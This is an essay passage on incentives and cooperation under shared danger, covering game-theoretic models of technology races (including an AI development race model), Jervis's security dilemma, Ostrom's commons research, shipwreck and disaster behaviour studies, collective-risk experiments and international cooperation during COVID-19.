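The same tools also help people who want to evade rules. A system that helps an official draft a regulation can help a company find the gaps in it, and one that predicts what each side in a negotiation will accept can help one side deceive the other. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about defending against hacking because defenders can look inside their own systems. In regulation, the company has that advantage, because the inspector doesn't know its business from the inside. The company can also start using a new tool within weeks,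 while a ministry has to find the budget, run a tender and satisfy its lawyers. Slow diffusion was supposed to give institutions time, but they may be the slowest to adopt the new tools.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Regulators also need a guarantee that their tools will be as good as those of the companies they inspect. Both guarantees would have to come from legislatures, which act slowly.

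## The case that incentives matter more than maturity

Legislators may act slowly because they are short-sighted, but also because they would gain nothing by acting fast. Some writers think incentives explain most failures to manage dangerous technologies, and the wisdom of the people involved explains little. They expect even selfish people to cooperate when they benefit from it, and wise people to fail when they are penalized for restraint. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, summarizes his claim that bad incentives could prevent even perfectly rational and intelligent people from carrying out a solution they can see.

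In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the decision theorist Yudkowsky discusses babies who cannot digest food and need feeding through a vein. For decades, American hospitals gave them a mixture whose only fat was soybean oil, and many suffered liver damage. In one small trial, 18 of 49 babies given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 given fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the better mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

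Nobody in this story wanted babies to die. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide gain little by helping. A scientist wins fame for a discovery, but not for the large follow-up study that would convince doctors. Sometimes decision-makers cannot tell whom to believe, because hundreds of people are demanding their attention. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Buyers use the advertising site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there. Nobody gains by moving first to a better site, even though everyone would be glad to stay there if they all moved at once.

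The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after the book came out. This shows that people can get out of such traps, though sometimes too slowly to help those harmed in the meantime.

### Two rivals and a shared danger

Suppose two rival governments each choose whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or race ahead. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

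Each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round, better foresight would not change the choice of leaders who care only about their own side. The altruism that Persson and Savulescu want would solve this game. Leaders who cared equally about both sides would add the two payoffs together and restrain, because restraining brings a total of 6 instead of 5 if the rival restrains, and 5 instead of 4 if it races.

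Officials do sometimes reason this way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The writer concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

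The game so far leaves out any danger from the technology. Suppose that if one or both sides race, each side faces an expected loss of x, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. If a catastrophe would lower each side's payoff by 30 and racing makes a catastrophe 10% likely, x is 3. The table shows the payoffs when x is 2.

| What the governments do | Payoffs without the danger | Payoffs when x is 2 |
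|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

If the rival restrains, a government gets 3 by restraining and 4 − x by racing, so restraint is better once x is more than 1. If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the government does, so it gets 1 − x by restraining and 2 − x by racing, and racing is still better. When x is more than 1, each side therefore does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game.

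Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Compared with racing, holding back gains a government x − 1 if the rival also holds back and loses it 1 if the rival races. Holding back does at least as well as racing on average if p(x − 1) ≥ 1 − p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/x. A government should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least one in two when x is 2, one in three when x is 3, or one in ten when x is 10. Two governments that both believe the danger is large can hold back with very little trust in each other.

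The result fails if one government does not believe in the danger. Suppose one government thinks x is 3, and the other thinks the warnings are exaggerated and x is 0.5. The sceptical government races because, on its own estimate, racing is better whatever the other does. The worried government expects this, and by its own estimate gets −1 if it races too and −2 if it restrains. So it also races, even though it regards the outcome as a disaster.

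Even wrongly suspecting that a rival doesn't believe in the danger can have this effect. A government that thinks x is 3 should race if it sees only a 25% chance that its rival takes the danger seriously enough to hold back. Yudkowsky describes a similar trap among investors, who may all think it silly to require company founders to have red hair but still refuse to fund a blond founder because they expect later investors to refuse. So even if scientists convince each government privately, each also has to know that the other is convinced. This is a reason for rivals to test dangerous systems together or publish their findings jointly.

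The 1/x rule also assumes that a single racer creates the full danger. If each racer instead adds a separate loss of x to both sides, each side does better by holding back whenever x is greater than 1, even if its rival races, so neither needs to trust the other.

However, a greater danger does not always make the game easier. Suppose a lone racer can be careful and so lowers each side's payoff by only 0.5, but two governments racing against each other lower each side's payoff by 3. A lone racer then gets 3.5 and the other government gets 0.5, but if both race, each gets −1. Each government would give way if it were certain its rival would race, so each tries to convince the other that it will. Game theorists call this Chicken, and Jervis warns that it can arise when conflict would be very damaging. He lists pretending not to understand the situation as one tactic, so a government in this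 game can gain by looking immature.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps make others less secure and provoke them to respond. Jervis contrasts this with precautions people take at home, such as putting bars on their windows, which protect them without threatening their neighbours. But when Britain built a navy large enough to protect its shipping, that navy could also attack any other country's trade, ports and colonies. American controls on chip exports raise the same problem if Chinese officials see a defensive measure as an attempt to hold their country back.

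States can end up in an arms race even if all of them would prefer to leave things as they are. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and a friendly government may give way to a hostile one. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from it and less from exploiting others, when a breakdown would harm them more, and when they expect the other side to cooperate.

He gives most weight to how much a government loses by being exploited. In the game with x at 2, a government that restrains itself while its rival races ends up 1 point worse off than if it had raced too. If some protection cut that loss to half a point, the government would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival will restrain itself, instead of one in two, to justify restraint. Geography explains much of the difference between British and Austrian policy after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could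 take a relaxed view of trouble in Europe because it was an island and could wait to see what an aggressor would do. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

Jervis calls Germany's behaviour before 1914 arrogant and erratic, but adds that "even wise German statesmen would have been hard put" to make the country very secure without alarming its neighbours. Germany lay between France and Russia, and any army that could hold off both could also defeat either one.

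The dilemma is weaker where defending is easier than attacking, because each state can then protect itself with forces that could not conquer anyone. It is also weaker where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then show its intentions by what it buys. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
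|---|---|---|
| Defensive forces look like offensive ones | Doubly dangerous, because attacking may be the best protection | States alarm one another, but all of them may still be able to feel safe |
| Defensive forces look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable |

Before the First World War, most European leaders thought they lived in the most dangerous of these worlds. They expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, so each had reason to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. The leaders were responding sensibly to incentives that did not exist, and they might have chosen differently if they had understood the weapons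 better.

AI systems that find flaws in software belong in the top row of the table, because attackers and defenders can both use that ability. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, defenders can gain more from such systems, which would put the systems in the right-hand column. If that view is wrong, governments with strong hacking tools are in a situation closer to Europe's in 1914, and they have less time to discover this than governments had then.

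Besides inspection, Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check on the other before risking more. Both measures give warning, though neither can guarantee what a later government will do.

### A race with one finish line

Small steps work because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose the two governments play the original game, without the shared danger, every year, and each will race for ever once the other has raced. A government that races first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Neither government benefits from racing first if there is always at least an even chance that the game will continue for another year. But the threat of punishment won't deter racing if the winner of the first race will be too far ahead to punish.

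*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this sort, in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful team gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

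The calculation is simplest if no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level, s, slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and taking victory from a rival is worth e times s. But each of the n teams would win one race in n anyway, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous, but a given cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

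The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same values of µ and e:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams that have it can judge when recklessness is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it cuts safety, and if all the teams are weak, a reckless one wins. When every team knows everyone's skill, the danger comes from close races. The leader can be only as safe as it can manage without prompting the runner-up to try to overtake, a level equal to its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

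However, more competitors can make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. For two teams with e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if they know everything and 56% if each knows only its own skill.

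Reducing enmity always helps. Halving it lowers the five-team figure from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little.

The model is deliberately simple. In it, every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, more safety always means less speed, and no regulator or agreement can hold anyone back. A company that believes safer AI also sells better would behave differently. But the result about information still matters for any plan to control AI, because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping a limit may also learn how far it has got. The paper notes that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. Inspections would therefore work best if they revealed whether a rival is being careful, and as little as possible about how close it is to winning.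 Public benchmark scores instead show every AI company where its competitors stand, and reveal much less about the precautions those competitors take.

### Different goods need different incentives

Mutual restraint between rivals is only one of the problems that states have to solve together. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. The book sorts these goods by whose effort determines whether they are supplied.

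- A single best effort needs only one capable state or a small group. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. This takes money, skill and usually some agreement about who pays. One review of *Why Cooperate?* observes that such goods still tend to be in short supply, because leaders would rather let other rich countries bear the cost.
- A weakest-link good depends on the state that does least. Polio can spread again from any country that still has it, so every government must finish the job. Some cannot do so without help, and threats are of little use against a government that lacks clinics or does not control its own territory.
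- A combined effort depends on the total of what all states do. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions does not require Monaco or Montenegro, but it does require most of the large emitters, and each of them is tempted to leave the work to the rest. They need a way of sharing the burden and some penalty for those who shirk.
- Mutual restraint depends on states not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Holding back may cost little money, but each state needs to see what the others are doing and to have some response if they cheat.

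In a talk about the book (Carnegie Council, *Why Cooperate?*, 2007), Barrett also discusses plain coordination, using international time as his example. A country that set its clocks by its own system would mostly inconvenience itself, so such a standard needs hardly any enforcement.

Managing AI includes all four of the harder kinds. One laboratory could discover a better way to make AI systems safe and publish it for everyone. Screening orders for dangerous DNA is a weakest-link problem, because a terrorist can look for the one supplier that doesn't screen. Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software is largely a combined effort. A pause in training the most powerful systems would be mutual restraint among the few countries able to train them.

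Confusing these problems wastes effort. Governments that wait for a worldwide treaty before paying for safety research are acting as if everyone had to take part, when a single best effort would do. An agreement among a few friendly countries to screen DNA orders covers too few countries, since dangerous customers can order from the others. The game with the 1/x rule combines restraint with a weakest link, because one racer can endanger both sides.

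### Cooperation without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Sharing them is a collective action problem, and many economists concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent overuse. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments are always better than users at managing these resources. Simply letting people talk to one another reduces overuse in experiments, although standard game theory predicts that it will make no difference.

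In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers did not have to be unselfish to keep it. The rule fitted their farms, and neighbours could easily check it by counting cows and looking at the hay. Ostrom compared many such arrangements and found that the long-lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions:

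1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
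7. Outside governments let the users organise themselves.
8. In larger systems, local bodies work within wider ones.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, meet the condition about boundaries fairly well, because there are few of them and they need enormous computing power. That will change if training becomes cheap or if companies publish models as capable as the best private ones. The condition about changing the rules is harder to meet, because a catastrophe would affect billions of people who have no say in what the companies do. Graduated penalties also work only if early offences are survivable. A villager who grazes one cow too many can pay a small fine and correct the mistake next year, but a first offence with an engineered pathogen might kill millions of people.

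Ostrom's communities also had time to adjust. The grass wore thin gradually and visibly, and the villagers expected their grandchildren to share the same pasture. Her findings are strong evidence that ordinary people can create good incentives for themselves without a ruler, but weaker evidence that governments or companies can do so while racing to develop a technology whose dangers they can't yet see.

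### Who builds the incentives

In the original game, a penalty of more than 1 on anyone who raced would end the prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be worse than restraint whatever the rival did, and neither government would need to trust the other. But governments would have to agree on the penalty, and someone would have to find out who is racing and impose it. Barrett (1999) says that in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, leaving states to decide for themselves is "fatal to the collective good".

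The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people need a state to keep the peace, and Taylor's *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* traces the influence of this idea on later arguments for the state. In Hobbes's account, everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all, but nobody has an incentive to hold back without a state, so it is rational for everyone to set up a government strong enough to keep the peace. But everyone would also like others to take on the burden and danger of setting it up, which is another collective action problem. The problem is harder between countries, because many people fear a world government more than the rivalries it would end.

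This objection is largely right. Agreeing on limits and enforcing them are two of the abilities that make institutions mature, so a government that lacks them cannot simply use incentives instead. Foresight matters too, because governments can respond to a shared danger only if someone has measured it and they believe the measurement. The incentive view is weakest when its supporters explain every failure by bad incentives and every success by good ones, since no event could then count against it.

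Still, building good incentives may take much less maturity than doing without them. A few officials can write a sound inspection agreement in a calm year, and later governments that are greedier or more frightened may keep it because breaking it would do them too much harm. Ostrom's villagers did not need exceptional virtue, and they could improve their rules gradually. Selfish actors can also build good incentives. A leading AI company may support limits that protect its lead, and a government may offer inspections because it wants to inspect its rival. Such bargains tend to favour whoever designs them. The League of Nations, for example, let the governing powers report on themselves.

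Incentives also determine less in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Once x is more than 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the same payoffs can lead to either. The outcome then depends on how well each government judges the other. Jervis gives examples of error in both directions. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". He did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union was honestly afraid, in which case more reassurance might have been the right policy. British leaders in the 1930s were so conscious of how an insecure Germany might feel that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and the reassurance they offered him was disastrous.

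## Whether people and states cooperate under threat

Rivals' expectations of each other in an assurance game depend partly on their beliefs about how frightened people behave. A growing danger will make agreement harder if frightened people look after themselves first, but if they pull together, a danger visible to everyone might produce restraint that years of diplomacy have not. Researchers have looked for evidence in shipwrecks, terrorist attacks, wars and games played for money. The pandemic that began in 2020 then tested governments as well as people.

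### Shipwrecks

The Titanic took two hours and forty minutes to sink in April 1912. About 70% of the women and children aboard survived, but only 20% of the men. The Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in May 1915, sank in eighteen minutes, and women survived no more often than men. The economists Frey, Savage and Torgler compared the two disasters in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms* (2010). They argued that the ships and their passengers were similar enough for time to explain the difference. On this view, people's first impulse is to flee, and they return to rules such as "women and children first" only if the danger lasts long enough.

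Two ships are a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. The Lusitania sank in wartime and leaned so far to one side that the crew could hardly launch half of its lifeboats. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. On the 16 ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, about 18% of the women and 35% of the men survived. Women had clearly higher survival rates than men on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, a British troopship that sank off South Africa in 1852, and clearly lower rates on 11.

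Crew members were about 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only nine of 16 captains went down with their ships. Women fared worse on British ships than on others, despite the British reputation for chivalry at sea. How quickly a ship sank made no measurable difference to women's chances of survival compared with men's. Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in such disasters.

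One study of shipwrecks suggests that the captain's orders affect who survives more than the time available to escape does. On the Titanic, the captain ordered that women and children should go first, and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. On the 16 less famous ships in the study, women's survival rate relative to men's was about 10 percentage points higher when the captain gave such an order, after allowing for other differences. This estimate is shaky because only three of those captains gave the order, and a simpler calculation puts the difference at 2 points, which could easily be chance. The order could also fail completely. When the American steamer Arctic sank off Newfoundland in 1854, the captain told his crew to put women and children first, but crewmen took many of the places in the boats, and every woman and child aboard died.

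Survival rates are only an indirect measure of behaviour. Men are on average stronger, and in the nineteenth century they wore lighter clothes and were more likely to be able to swim, so a woman might drown even though the men near her had tried to help. Elinder and Erixson accept that a small gap in survival between the sexes would be hard to interpret, but they think this gap is too large for men to have generally given up their places. They seem right about places in lifeboats, but survival rates don't show how often people helped in ways that required less sacrifice.

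### Strangers on a train

On 7 July 2005 suicide bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in London, killing 52 people. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Selfish behaviour was rare and helping was more common. Some people took risks for strangers while they still believed they might die. In *20 years since the London bombings* (2025), Drury writes that survivors waited more than 15 minutes for the emergency services. While they waited, they shared water, tied tourniquets, lifted one another and worked together to take off train doors. They left the trains in an orderly line.

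Drury and colleagues attribute what the passengers did to group identity. In their account, people who share a fate start to think of themselves as "us" instead of "me", and they then care more about others in the same position. Friendship cannot explain what the passengers did, because they were commuters and few of them knew each other.

An older explanation is that everyday social norms continue in emergencies, and *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019) reviews evidence for it. In a deadly crush at a concert by the rock band The Who, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men. During the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a nightclub in Kentucky, people gave more help to the old and infirm than to the able-bodied. The review also covers another older explanation, that existing relationships lead people to stay with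 family and friends even at some risk. Elinder and Erixson's figures are consistent with that risk, since passengers who travelled in groups were less likely to survive than those who travelled alone.

Norms don't explain everything that happened in London, though. *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting* (2021) points out that no ordinary rule requires people to risk their lives for others, yet in emergencies they commonly do. Group identity can account for that, but the evidence for it comes mostly from what survivors told interviewers or journalists. Survivors may be reluctant to mention their own selfishness, and there is no testimony from those who died, some of whom may have been ignored.

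In London, strangers were helping one another within minutes, which conflicts with the claim that decent behaviour needs time. Other research on time pressure is also divided. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) sets out two opposite predictions. If people's intuitive choices tend to be cooperative, haste should make them more helpful. But people also hate losses, so someone who could die should have a very strong urge to escape. In *Time Pressure Weakens Social Norm Maintenance in Third-Party Punishment* (2023), participants could pay to punish a person who had divided money unfairly. Those who had to decide quickly thought more about their own interests and did less to uphold the norm when the division was very unfair.

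Scarcity probably explains more of the difference between the ships and the trains than time does. A passenger who tied a tourniquet on a bombed train gave up some time and accepted some danger, but saving the injured person did not take away the helper's own means of escape. On a ship with too few lifeboats, each person who takes a place leaves one fewer for the others, so passengers have a strong reason to behave badly even if the ship sinks slowly and they have plenty of time. Norms then determine who ought to go first, and an officer with a pistol may make people obey. Group identity can lead people to cooperate without the officer, but this is much harder when only some of the group can live.

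### Officials who expect panic

Officials often plan for a public that will panic, which can make a disaster worse. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Clarke and Chess propose that elites may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, when someone posted the bacteria to journalists and senators. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it illustrates these possibilities without measuring how often officials panic.

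After Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, officials repeated rumours, most of them false, of murder and rape among the people sheltering in the Superdome stadium. The mayor also took police officers off rescue work to stop looting. Some looting did happen, and a mayor cannot ignore it, but the decision left fewer officers to rescue people. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) cites field research which found that helping others was by far the most common response to the hurricane, despite widespread reports of the opposite.

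Fear of panic also leads officials to keep quiet. In March 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played down the new coronavirus because he didn't want to create a panic. Citizens who would have taken precautions together then had less reason to do so. An institution can therefore fail to prepare the public for a danger its leaders have seen, because they do not trust people to stay calm.

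### Paying to avoid a disaster

In a collective-risk game, experimenters give a group money that it will lose, with some probability, unless its members together pay enough to reach a target. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game with groups of six. Each player started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The experimenters spent the common account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If a group reached €120, its members took home what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, that they lost it all.

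A fair share is €20, or €2 a round. If the other five players each pay their €20, they contribute €100 in total. The sixth player can then pay €20 to reach the target and keep the remaining €20, or pay nothing and hope to keep all €40.

| Chance that a failed group loses its money | Kept by paying a fair share | Average kept by paying nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
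| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right, financially, not to pay. A group in which nobody pays does better on average than one that reaches the target, so failing to reach it is not a sign of immaturity. At 50%, the two choices are worth the same on average. The 90% game is the only one in which a player clearly does best by paying if the others pay, which makes it an assurance game. Half of the groups playing it still failed, although every member knew the odds and stood to gain five times as much by succeeding.

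The game therefore supports both the hopeful and the gloomy view of people under threat. Cooperation increased with danger, and the number of successful groups rose from zero to five. But even with a 90% chance of losing everything, half of the ten groups failed. Ten groups are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate of 30% or 70% could easily produce five successes.

Szekely and colleagues later ran a longer version of the game in Spain in 2018, with one round a day for 28 days. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* reports that each of the six players in a group received 100 points a day, and the group had to spend at least 300 to avert that day's risk. Szekely and colleagues concluded that a higher risk strengthened norms of cooperation and made people contribute more, so the effect of danger isn't limited to experiments held in a single session.

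Talking also helps people cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) studied groups of 3, 7 or 11 players, some of which could exchange simple messages about their mood and expectations, and found that the messages reversed inaction. Ostrom found the same benefit from talking in experiments on shared resources. This is encouraging for governments, which can talk to each other whenever they like.

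Inequality makes the burden harder to share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The players divided the effort unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. Countries are far more unequal than these players, and a poor country that suspects it is paying for a rich one can leave the negotiations.

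### Where the edge lies

In all these games the players know exactly how much they have to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they don't. It had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each player started with €31. They could spend €1 on up to ten chips at 10 cents each, and €10 on up to ten more at €1 each. The remaining €20 was set aside so that nobody would lose their own money. Every chip a player contributed paid all ten players 5 cents each. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost a further sum.

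In the simplest version, the group needed to contribute 150 chips, and each player would lose €15 if it fell short. A fair share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6. Cooperation was safe if the others could be relied on to contribute their shares, because a player then ended up with €32.50 by doing the same and €22.75 by contributing nothing.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the loss, the threshold, or both uncertain. The uncertain loss could be anything between €10 and €20, and the uncertain threshold anything between 100 and 200 chips. A spinning wheel on a computer set each uncertain value after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

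| What the players did not know | Chips the average group pledged | Chips it contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm. In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, players gave so little that disaster was certain wherever the threshold fell, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%. With a known threshold, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one player broke a pledge. With an uncertain threshold, about four players in five gave less than they had pledged.

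The payoffs explain the collapse. When the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and each also receives 5 cents for the chip. Someone who buys a €1 chip therefore gets back only 20 cents, though the ten players together get €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player would like the others to buy more chips but loses money by buying one. If the threshold is known to be 150, the 150th chip prevents the disaster, which is worth well over €1 to whoever buys it.

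This suggests that a little uncertainty should be harmless. At the same prices, an expensive chip pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing €15 by about 6.3 percentage points. Each chip does this as long as the possible thresholds span no more than about 16 chips, such as from 142 to 158. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that people's behaviour changed sharply near the predicted dividing line. Scientists do not have to remove all doubt about a threshold to make cooperation possible, but narrowing a very wide range to a fairly wide one may have no effect.

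The warning about shared dangers is serious because few of them have a known threshold. Nobody knows how much a pathogen would have to change to spread easily between people, or how capable an AI model would have to be to let an amateur make one. Tests that show where the danger begins could add much more than the statements campaigners often make that it is enormous, which may add little if governments already believe it is large. If the threshold can't be found, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives directly, for example with trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty.

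The experiment has its own limits. The threshold was an arbitrary number, and contributing brought a player no separate benefit, whereas a government that improves its hospitals to prepare for a pandemic gets better hospitals even if the pandemic never comes. The players also paid only once, after one round of talks, but governments can raise their contributions as they learn more.

### War and the people next door

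In the games, the danger comes from nature. When it comes from other people, cooperation can increase on each side without making peace more likely. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that people who had experienced more violence in a war tended to cooperate more afterwards, joining local groups more often and behaving more generously in experiments. According to *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, the experimental evidence came from 16 papers covering places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Georgia, Israel and 35 countries in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

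Cooperative people may have been more exposed to war, rather than made cooperative by it. Fighters might attack the best-organised villages, for instance, or selfish people might flee first. Such explanations are less likely because the pattern appears in so many different wars, and they would have to work the same way in each, but they can't be ruled out.

The most important question here is whether the extra cooperation extends to outsiders. Bauer and colleagues found some indication that war mainly strengthens generosity towards people's own group, and they warned that the greater cohesion might therefore do little for peace. This finding is tentative because they had less evidence on behaviour towards outsiders. The group that a threat unites also depends on who was on the same side. In Tajikistan, where the civil war of the 1990s often divided neighbours in the same community, Cassar,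 Grosjean and Whitt found that exposure to violence reduced trust within localities and made people rely more on their relatives.

States also cooperate against a common enemy. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on an enormous scale against Germany, but within two years of victory the Soviet Union and the other two were rivals. If two governments see a dangerous technology mainly as the other's weapon, fear of it will unite each country and push the two further apart. For fear to bring them together, they would have to see the technology itself, or a third party who might misuse it, as a threat to both.

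### Governments in the pandemic

COVID-19 was a common threat of this kind. It endangered every country, and within weeks of its appearance governments everywhere had reason to want it contained. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* observes that disease differs from a flood or a bombing because getting close to people to help them can itself be dangerous. Governments, however, could help one another from a distance.

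Scientists cooperated quickly. On 11 January 2020, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genome of the COVID-19 virus through a colleague in Australia, and vaccine designers in several countries began using it within days. The Chinese authorities were less open. On 3 January, police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning his colleagues about the illness, and on 12 January officials ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

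When supplies ran short, governments behaved more like the passengers on the sinking ships. Germany banned exports of most protective medical equipment in early March 2020, and France requisitioned its masks. Italy asked the rest of the European Union for masks and at first received none. By late April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic. A ban can protect a country's hospitals for a few weeks, but it raises prices for everyone else and encourages other countries to impose their own. Those bans can hurt the first country in turn, since a country that makes masks may depend on a neighbour for ventilator parts.

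The same thing happened with vaccines, despite a serious attempt to prevent it. In 2020 international health bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly and share them among rich and poor countries, aiming to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries had already signed their own contracts with manufacturers, some for several times as many doses as they had people. In January 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given just 25 doses.

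COVAX then relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. In March 2021, as a second wave began in India, the government halted most vaccine exports, and COVAX did not receive the company's vaccine again until November. It shipped its billionth dose in January 2022, just after its deadline for delivering about two billion, and had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. COVAX probably prevented millions of deaths, a large achievement for an organisation with no power over its members, but it did little to protect poor countries in the year when vaccines were scarce.

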